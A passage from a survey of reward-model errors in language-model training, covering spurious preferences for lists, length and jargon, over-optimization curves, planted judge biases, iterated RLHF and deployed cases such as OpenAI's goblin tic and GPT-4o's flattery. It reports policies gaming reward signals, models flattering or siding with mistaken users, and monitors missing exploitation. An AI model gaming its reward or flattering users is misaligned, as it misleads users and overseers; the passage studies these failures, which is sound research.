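| List formatting | Rewriting (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Reward models choose the list 89.5% of the time, people about as often |
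| Elaborate style | Giving it to the right or the wrong answer (Liu and colleagues) | Accuracy of 91.3% or 41.3% |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | Adding a wrong suggestion to the prompt (Fein and colleagues) | Reward models side with the user 23.7 to 63.3% of the time |
| Vagueness | Rewriting (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Reward models choose the vague answer about 61% of the time |
| Exclamation marks | Sorting existing pairs (Shinoda and colleagues) | Accuracy is 7 to 20 points higher when the better answer has more |
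| Overlap with the prompt | Sorting existing pairs (Shinoda and colleagues) | Between 3 points lower and 2 points higher when the better answer has more |

The percentages for edited pairs show how often a reward model scored one answer higher than the other, not how much higher. A reward model that gives lists a tiny bonus will still score the list higher almost every time if the two answers are otherwise equal.

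### Labelers' taste, accident or pretrained model

A reward model may favor a feature because labelers like it, because it happened to be more common in winning answers in one sample, or because the pretrained network makes it easy to learn. New human votes on answers edited to change the feature can show whether people like it. Retraining on a fresh sample of labels would show whether the model favors the feature because of chance in the original sample, and changing the pretrained network while keeping the labels fixed would show the network's influence.

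The preference for lists seems to reflect human taste. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs and found that when only one answer was structured, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. The new voters also preferred lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data, but a 65.5% preference in the labels can become 89.5% in a reward model's choices without amplification. A reward model that learned the imbalance exactly would add log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, to the score of a structured answer, and so would always choose that answer in an otherwise equal pair.

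Jargon looks more like an error by the reward models. When only one answer in a training pair had jargon, labelers chose that answer 54.4% of the time, but the new voters chose the answer with jargon in only 20.9% of edited pairs. Jargon may come with expertise in ordinary data, but the edits added jargon without adding expertise. A reward model that learned the association would still give credit for the jargon. This experiment can't show whether the cause is in the training data or in the pretrained networks.

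The effect of length depends heavily on training, since the older reward model rewarded longer responses and several newer ones penalized them. The preference for agreeing with the user also seems to depend on training. Fein and colleagues tested two reward models that were built on Llama 3.1 8B but had different preference training, and these favored the user's wrong suggestions 30.8% and 58.3% of the time. Two models with Skywork's preference training but different networks of about the same size had rates of 30.8% and 23.7%. Preference training therefore made the larger difference, although each comparison involves only two models. Size also mattered, since a Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters favored wrong suggestions 43.1% of the time.

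Liu and colleagues also argue that reliance on surface features develops during reward-model training. Their method gives less weight to training pairs whose margins change a lot under surface edits. When they measured these changes only before training, the reward model scored 66.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 69.0% after ordinary training. When they kept measuring throughout training, it scored 73.1%. These results don't rule out a contribution from the pretrained network. A new scoring head usually starts with arbitrary weights, so its early scores would be a poor measure of how strongly the network already represents style.

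An experiment on text classifiers separates the two causes better. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two pretrained networks, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found ten surface cues, such as negation, that predicted the right label in the data, and edited each one out to see whether the network's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the cues and RoBERTa on six, and this held across three random seeds. One cue strongly predicted the label but affected neither network, so a model need not rely on a cue just because it is in the data. The choice of pretrained network can also matter more than the random seed. If reward models behave similarly, an ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds would keep these errors.

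The preference for elaborate style and the tendency to side with a mistaken user appear in reward models with different pretrained networks and training data, so they are shared errors. The preference for lists is also shared, but it's an error only insofar as people like lists for reasons other than usefulness. Models trained on the Skywork data probably share a preference for jargon and vagueness, though Bharadwaj and colleagues report averages over their four models, which can hide differences. Errors about length are shared mainly among models whose developers handled length in the same way.

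Exclamation marks were associated with higher accuracy in all three reward models that Shinoda and colleagues tested, but without an edit test we can't be certain that the marks caused it. Overlap with the prompt was associated with higher accuracy in two of the models and lower accuracy in the third, so that association could be an accident of training or of the benchmark. Retraining one reward model on several fresh samples of labels and repeating the edits on each version would test for such accidents directly, but none of these studies reports doing so. The closest evidence is from leave-out experiments by Verhoeven and colleagues, where a preference for longer answers remained after averaging over reward models trained on different samples of users.

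### Is the length effect really about information?

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects to treating length as merely a spurious feature. As Fein and colleagues summarize it, the paper argues for separating how desirable an answer is from how much information it contains. A longer answer about a medicine may win because it mentions a side effect that the shorter one leaves out, so a reward model that ignored length entirely might undervalue complete answers. The overcorrected reward models are some evidence for this, and Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which attempts to remove length bias also overcorrected and hurt performance.

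Fein and colleagues reply that they ask only that length not decide the ranking when correctness is fixed, and in particular that it not make a wrong answer win. They don't expect a reward model to ignore length in general. Math suits this test because a solution can be made longer without becoming more correct. The longer version may explain the solution better, but that is another reason to rank it above a wrong answer. When a newer reward model ranks it below one, that is an error whether or not length should affect the score.

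Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answers longer and change nothing else. People usually preferred the shorter version, while reward models usually preferred the longer one, which suggests that reward models give credit for length that people don't value. However, the rewriting sometimes changed the information too. In the paper's example, the longer answer about exercise adds that jogging should last at least 30 minutes a day. Since GPT-4o was asked only for length, the test also provides little evidence about answers that are long because they contain more information.

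Both sides can be right, because longer responses in ordinary data tend to contain more information, and reward models also give higher scores to extra length that adds none. The edit tests establish that reward models credit length alone, but they don't measure how much of the overall length effect this explains. The difference between length and information matters most once a policy starts to optimize the score, because the policy can add words more easily than information.

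### Surface cues inside the benchmarks

There are other cases like the boxed math answers in RewardBench. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2 for surface cues that predict which answers are correct. They had a language model propose cues as short programs, such as one that checks whether an answer exceeds 300 words. They kept a cue only if it predicted correctness in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

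They found such cues in five of the six domains, and the table gives one example from each. The last column follows from the odds ratios they report.

| Domain | Cue | Share correct with the cue | Share correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | More than 300 words | 18% | about 58% |
| Safety | Apologetic language | 89% | about 24% |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | 86% | about 21% |
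| Factuality | Section headings | 47% | about 24% |
| Ties (questions with several right answers) | Much longer than the prompt | 16% | about 28% |

In the sixth domain, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate cues passed. This domain may have no surface cues, or only cues that are hard to write as a short program.

Some of these cues may be related to the quality of the answer. In the safety domain, an apology often comes with a refusal, which may be the right response to the question. The opening phrase in math is harder to justify as a cue because it does not indicate whether the solution is right. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether reward models use any of these cues, so it is unknown how much the cues raise scores on the benchmark.

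The length cues are a particular concern because they favor short answers, and newer reward models already overcorrect in that direction. In the focus and ties domains, a reward model can gain accuracy just by scoring long answers lower. The Skywork model on Llama 3.1 8B, which penalized longer correct answers in math, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues tested it. This bias may not explain its lead, but a high score on the benchmark would not reveal the bias.

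## Experiments on how policies find and exploit errors

A policy can exploit an error in its reward model without planning to. During training it samples many answers, and some happen to have a feature that the reward model overrates. Those answers score well, so training makes them more likely, and the feature appears more often in the next batch.

Best-of-n sampling shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose 5% of a policy's answers end with a compliment to the user, and the reward model gives compliments a bonus that outweighs every other difference. Best-of-16 then returns a compliment whenever at least one of the 16 samples has one, which happens 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, of the time, although the policy has not changed. With 64 samples, users get a compliment 96% of the time.

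Reinforcement learning repeats the selection and stores the result in the policy's weights, so a much smaller bonus is enough. Under the earlier formula for the best possible policy, a bonus of 0.3 with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a compliment by e³, or about 20. If compliments are otherwise unrelated to the score, the share of responses containing one rises from 5% to 51%.

The policy has to produce a feature before training can reinforce it. Suppose the reward model gives a bonus for compliments, but only one answer in 10,000 contains one. If GRPO compares eight answers per prompt, about one group in 1,250 contains a compliment, and the policy learns nothing about the bonus from the other groups. Because training reinforces whole answers, a feature that the reward model ignores can also become more common if it happens to appear in high-scoring answers.

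### Measuring over-optimization with a gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the standard way to measure over-optimization with a gold reward:

1. The gold reward, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, compares pairs of answers and always marks the one it scores higher as chosen. This gave 100,000 preference pairs, including 10,000 for validation.
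2. Reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters train on these pairs.
3. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters optimizes one reward model's score, using best-of-n or PPO. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.
4. The gold reward scores the policy's answers.

The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting version, and let R(d) be the gain in average gold reward since the start. Two formulas fitted the results:

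best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how fast that improvement shrinks. Both are fitted constants that depend on the method and the reward model. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under the second, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The second formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

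For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples. This gives 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted results well up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their gold rewards are more similar at the same reward-model score, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

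The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A reward model with 12 million parameters selected these best-of-n answers.

| Samples | Selected answer, in brief | Reward model's score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels, with a confused explanation | −0.19 | −0.52 |
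| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole for exploring rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water through | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten samples, the system gives the right answer. More samples turn up wrong answers that the small reward model likes better.

The reinforcement-learning formula also describes DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward and reported that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

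### Larger reward models, more comparisons and more epochs

With the number of comparisons fixed at 90,000, policies reached a higher gold reward with larger reward models. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, so the benefit came from a smaller β. In the best-of-n formula, halving β while α stays the same doubles the highest possible gain. Two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters performed close to chance, and Gao and colleagues left them out of the fits.

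Reward models also needed a minimum number of comparisons to learn much. With fewer than about 2,000, models of every size had a loss close to chance, and optimizing their scores improved the gold reward very little. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need substantially fewer comparisons to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their set-up.

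The reward models below the threshold may have trained for too few steps. To check this, Gao and colleagues compared training for four epochs on a small dataset with training for one epoch on a dataset four times as large. A model that gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of 0.693.

| Comparisons | Epochs | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 |
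| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 |

Training the reward model for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the gold reward after optimization, while training it on four times as much data raised the gold reward substantially. This is one of the few experiments that vary the reward model's epochs and then measure the effect on optimized answers.

The lack of harm may not carry over to human data. The gold reward labeled every pair consistently, so the dataset had no mistaken or contradictory labels for a reward model to memorize. The reward models had also learned very little from the 2,000 comparisons, and their validation loss was still falling slightly, so they had not begun to overfit.

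A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for policies capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

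They also found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Why quality falls instead of leveling off

Ordinary noise in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that when the score rises by one point, expected true quality rises by

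variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better than average. Half of the apparent gain is false, but a higher score still means a better answer. This kind of noise makes the reward model's score too optimistic, but it never makes further optimization harmful.

For quality to fall, some errors must grow as the policy moves away from the answers in the training data. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers are always better within the training data, the reward model learns to favor length, and the policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They expect such errors to account for most of β, and a smaller β in larger reward models to reflect better behavior on unfamiliar answers.

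This argument does not show whether chance errors or shared errors cause the fall. Two reward models may share an error by extending the same trend too far, but a large enough chance error can also reverse the ranking. In the three-armed bandit of Zhu and colleagues, a single unlucky comparison leads the policy to the wrong arm.

Human evaluations also show quality falling when a policy is optimized too strongly against a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions went against people's preferences.

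The most heavily optimized policy wrote in a strange style. Its summaries of posts about taking up gymnastics, a saved password and old scars all contain "negatively effecting", "want change this" and a plea for help, and two misspell "postpones" in the same way. The summaries still convey roughly what each post is about.

Labelers are unlikely to have chosen such summaries, so the reward model probably didn't learn to favor this style from their choices. More likely, the training data contained nothing like it, and the reward model's score for it was arbitrary. Scoring the summaries with an independent reward model would help show whether the error was specific to this one, but Stiennon and colleagues don't report doing so.

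### Retraining on the policy's own answers

If errors grow on unfamiliar answers, one remedy is to label the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If α and β stay the same and the policy covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward is βd·log k higher than with a single reward model. Each added round helps less, with the second adding 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

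*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled a pair of answers to each prompt. A new 70-million-parameter reward model was trained on these labels for five epochs, and a 410-million-parameter policy was then trained against it with PPO. Most configurations were run with eight random seeds.

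Every round improved the results, but most methods gained little after the third. The improvement was clearest when the policy had moved far from its starting point. In the first round, the average gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the reward stayed above zero even past that point for policies that restarted from the original model each round. Every method still showed some over-optimization.

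Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to use the labels from earlier rounds:

| Training data for the new reward model | Comparisons in round four | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the latest round only | 1,000 | Much better than after one round |
| An equal sample from every round | 1,000 | Slightly better than the latest round only |
| All labels from every round | 4,000 | Best |

The first row suggests that fresh answers help even when the number of comparisons stays the same. They train the reward model on the kind of text the policy now writes. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds did better still, probably in large part because it provided more comparisons, since an equal sample from all rounds helped only slightly. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far did not clearly improve on using the newest one, at least for the smaller reward models.

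Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. This casts doubt on the estimate by Gao and colleagues, which is based on the policy continuing from where it stopped. The estimate may still hold if each round ends before quality falls, but these runs trained for a fixed 6,000 steps.

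Repeated retraining can also fit the reward model too closely to the answers one policy has produced. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by McKinney and colleagues in which reward models that had trained alongside one policy could fail when a new policy trained against them. The first policy may never have produced some of the answers the new one finds, so no one had labeled them. A developer who restarts the policy therefore needs the reward model to handle early answers as well as late ones, which may be another reason pooling worked best.

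### A maze agent trained on 100 preferences

The experiments by Gao and colleagues include small datasets, but their averages do not show what a policy does with a badly fitted reward. This can be seen in a simpler task. In *Argumentative Reward Learning*, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) trained an agent to move through a maze toward a goal. They recorded 100 random paths of 20 steps each, asked a person to choose between pairs of them, and trained a reward model on 100 of these choices.

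The reward model had overfitted, even though it ranked 79.8% of test pairs correctly, which would be good for a reward model trained on human judgments of chatbot answers. It gave a high reward for moving down near the starting point, and the agent learned only to move down. All three training runs ended at exactly the same distance from the goal, which suggests that the reward caused the failure, not bad luck in policy training.

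Ward and colleagues then expanded the same 100 human choices into 4,115 labeled pairs. They grouped paths that stayed close together, found which of two groups won more of the human comparisons, and applied that result to all the paths in both groups. The table gives the average distance to the goal after 15 minutes of policy training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy on test pairs | Distance to the goal |
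|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | 0.65 |
| 100 human choices | 79.8% | 0.97 |
| 100 human choices, extended to 4,115 pairs | 84.7% | 0.69 |
| 200 human choices | 89.6% | 0.93 |
| 200 human choices, extended to 4,115 pairs | 89.3% | 0.50 |
| 4,115 pairs labeled with the true reward | 89.5% | 0.84 |

The last three reward models were almost equally accurate, yet the agents ended up at very different distances from the goal. Distance is a crude measure in a maze, where the path may lead away from the goal for a while, but heat maps of the rewards support the result. The reward learned from the extended labels varied sensibly across the whole maze, while the reward learned from the original 100 choices was concentrated in a few places.

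Moving down looks like a chance error, since few comparisons constrained the reward in most of the maze and the network had to extrapolate. The extended labels corrected the error without any new information from people. However, Ward and colleagues trained only one reward model on the 100 choices. With 100 different choices, the agent might have learned to move left, or it might have moved down again because of something in the maze or the network.

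### How much of the policy's gain is length

In language models, the reward model error that policies exploit most visibly is a preference for longer answers. Singhal and colleagues measured how much of a policy's gain in score came from this preference. They grouped answers from before and after PPO by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared average scores within each group. Any gain that remained could not come from a shift to longer answers.

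| Dataset | Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | Share of the score gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (open-ended questions) | 100 → 230 | 2.0% |
| RLCD (artificial pairs of chat answers) | 59 → 94 | 27.2% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53.4% |

On WebGPT, the policy raised its score almost entirely by writing longer answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that length mattered less on Stack because the starting answers were already close to the maximum length. The quality of answers to technical questions may also depend more on things other than length.

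Tripling the strength of the KL penalty shortened answers on WebGPT to 120 tokens, but still only 15.1% of the gain came from anything other than length. That share was 56.5% on Stack and fell to 19.1% on RLCD. The stronger penalty thus limited how far the policy moved but did not reliably change which feature it exploited.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on answer length. The reward was highest at a chosen target length and lower for shorter or longer answers. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models then compared the policies' answers with those from before PPO.

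| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward model | 58% | 63% | 58% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 64% | 59% |
| Longest of eight samples, without PPO | 48% | 52% | 57% |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% | 51% | 58% |

The learned reward models did no better than the length formula by this measure. This may be partly because the simulated annotators also favor long answers. Length can't be the only factor, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than training with the length formula but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty caused this difference. Repetitive padding is improbable under the starting model, so the penalty may push the policy to lengthen its answers with more descriptive text instead.

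Length explained less of the improvement in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, where people judged the summaries. Their best policy wrote longer summaries than the human-written ones, and correcting for length lowered people's preference for the policy's summaries by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Summaries had to be shorter than 48 tokens, which left less room for padding. The reward model still favored longer summaries. When labelers' edits made a summary both better and shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

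A policy's capacity may also affect how much it relies on length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models, and models with smaller KL budgets, relied on length more. Correcting for length in the training objective did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse, so the policies apparently exploited other features instead.

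### Planting a known bias in the judge

A learned reward model has many overlapping errors, which makes it hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit a particular one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known error. Their environment, CHERRL, uses a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model that scores answers against a written list of criteria, instead of a reward model trained on preference pairs. CHERRL therefore can't test what happens when a reward model overfits a small dataset, but it can show how quickly a policy finds an existing error.

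Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, instruction following and health questions. The training reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. They did one run for each feature on each task, eight in total.

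They dated the start of exploitation to the step by which two signals had each passed a threshold. The signals were the gap between the biased score and the ordinary one, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. This is the odds of the feature appearing in successful answers divided by the odds of it appearing in unsuccessful ones. A ratio of 0.53 means the odds were about half as high for successful answers. The last column gives the trained policy's score on a benchmark for its own task.

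| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Particular format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

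Within each task, the policy exploited features earlier if they were already associated with success. Wang and colleagues call this discoverability. They argue that ordinary training makes successful answers more common, along with the features associated with them, even before the bonus has much effect, while features associated with failure have to spread against that trend. The policy exploited the features in the same order when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0, although a larger bonus sped up discovery.

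Six runs is a small sample, and the features also differ in how often the policy produces them at the start. Rarity alone could delay discovery, as in the compliments example. In the two remaining runs, which rewarded blessings in instruction following and the particular format in health answers, the policy never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the features' rarity in those tasks and think longer training might have changed the result.

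They distinguish discovery from exploitability, which is how fast exploitation grows after discovery. In five of the six runs, the feature spread rapidly within 100 steps. The exception was the format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When asked directly to produce each feature, the untrained policy succeeded at least 95% of the time with the words, blessings and self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the format. This difficulty seems to be why the policy exploited the format slowly.

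The planted biases damaged performance on the tasks. Training without any bonus raised the instruction-following score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the health score from 42.8 to 47.4. All six policies that exploited a bonus scored lower than the policies trained without one, and four ended below their starting scores. Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage in both tasks, so an error that appears late in training can still be harmful.

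On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where a language model compares answers, the scores of some of these policies barely fell. The policy that learned self-praise on instruction following scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 after training without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favors some of the same features as the training judge. If so, the benchmark shares the training judge's error and can't detect it.

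Exploitation was also easy to miss in individual answers. Two monitors that examined training one step at a time failed to detect it in three of the six runs. An AI agent that compared early answers with later ones detected it in all six, and its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average.

The link between success and early discovery may also hold for trained reward models. Spurious features correlate with preference in the training data. If they also correlate with preference in the policy's own answers, the policy should find them early. Reward models trained on similar data are likely to reward the same features. An accidental bonus for a rare phrase would usually have no such correlation, and the policy might never come across it. This is an inference from a prompted judge with planted errors, and nobody has yet tested it on reward models with known chance errors.

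### Limits of the gold reward

A gold reward is itself a model, and it makes mistakes. In the riddle above, it scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge, the right answer, at 0.48, so the switch from the sponge to the pothole counts as an improvement in the experiment.

The same problem affects the measurement of over-optimization as a whole. Gao and colleagues built the gold reward model and the smaller reward models on the same family of pretrained networks, and they acknowledge that such models' scores may be substantially correlated. As in the tests of Iterative Data Smoothing, the design can't detect an error that the gold reward model shares with the smaller ones. They consider the design's main limitation to be that it leaves out any mismatch between what labelers choose and what they want.

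Results in this design improve with more data, which suggests that part of the measured error is due to chance. They also improve with larger reward models, which suggests that part comes from the limits of small networks. But this design can't be used to estimate what fraction of all exploitable errors is due to chance, because it hides many of the shared errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the same design, so its results on ensembles have the same limitation.

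Other ways of judging policies avoid some of these problems. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) tested policies on four benchmarks while they trained on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward model's score rose steadily, but most of the improvement on the benchmarks came early in training. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) used separate, highly accurate reward models as judges and found that policies did best when the reward model they trained against was only moderately accurate. Like the maze results, this suggests that a reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs only partly predicts how well it trains a policy.

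There is still little evidence on how the number of epochs used to train a reward model affects the policy. Gao and colleagues found no effect with consistent labels and 2,000 comparisons. Malik and colleagues found small differences, which do not settle the question. *RLHFPoison* (2023), a study of tampered preference data, found that a reward model learned a planted preference best at one number of epochs but passed it on to the policy most strongly at another. Wolf and colleagues used five epochs throughout, so they did not test whether one epoch would have led to less over-optimization.

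A more direct experiment would be to train reward models on a few thousand noisy human labels for different numbers of epochs, then train policies against each one well past the point where quality peaks. Training several reward models for each number of epochs, on separate samples of labels, would show whether the policies exploit the same features or different ones.

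## What deployed systems have shown

AI companies rarely publish controlled experiments on the rewards used to train their products. A few have traced a model's odd behavior to the reward that encouraged it, and their accounts give some idea of how the errors seen in laboratory experiments affect users.

### A reward that favored goblins

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

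Both words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. That personality, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with it as without it. Its instructions partly explain this, because they told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. But mentions seemed to rise with each new model, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit.

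OpenAI examined answers that its models had written during reinforcement learning. For each reward signal, it compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers to the same task that contained neither. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out that goblins just appeared more often in tasks where scores were high, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the word. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. Replacing the goblins with ordinary words and rescoring the answers would have separated the two effects. The 76.2% figure also doesn't measure the size of the bonus, which may have been small. But even a small bonus can change a policy's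 behavior a lot, and in the experiments with planted biases, policies quickly found a bonus for particular words.

The reward applied only to prompts with the Nerdy personality, yet the habit spread to other prompts. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers that mention goblins rose from 1% to 3%, the share of other answers that do so might rise from 0.01% to 0.03%. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a change that makes a word more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after another.

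Developers often include answers from reinforcement learning in the examples they use for supervised fine-tuning. As the rewarded answers mentioned goblins more often, so did these examples, and training on them made the model still more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

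OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. To curb this in its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI added an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports. The instruction makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's question.

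This loop can spread a chance error from one reward to many models. Even if the preference for goblins was an accident that would have disappeared had OpenAI rebuilt the reward, every model fine-tuned on the favored answers can pick up the habit. OpenAI notes that developers may also reuse such answers in preference data, where they could influence new reward models. Removing the original reward would then not be enough to eliminate the habit.

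It is unclear whether the preference began as an accident. OpenAI calls its source a "reward signal" and does not explain how it was built. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls it a reward model. But it could have been a general-purpose language model grading answers against a written description of the personality, in which case there were no preference pairs to memorize. If it was a trained reward model, labelers may have liked creature metaphors, or a few winning answers may have happened to contain them. In the second case, training for too many epochs could have strengthened the preference, but OpenAI has published neither the labels nor the number of epochs.

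### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

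A second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

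This can happen without any reward model getting worse. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the frank answer leads by 0.12. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, so training pushes the policy toward flattery. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

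OpenAI's offline tests covered areas such as math, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users, seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

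The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward was based on. If users give flattering answers more thumbs-up ratings, flattery raises both the reward and the test result. Similarly, the gold-reward experiments can miss an error that the gold reward shares with the reward model under test.

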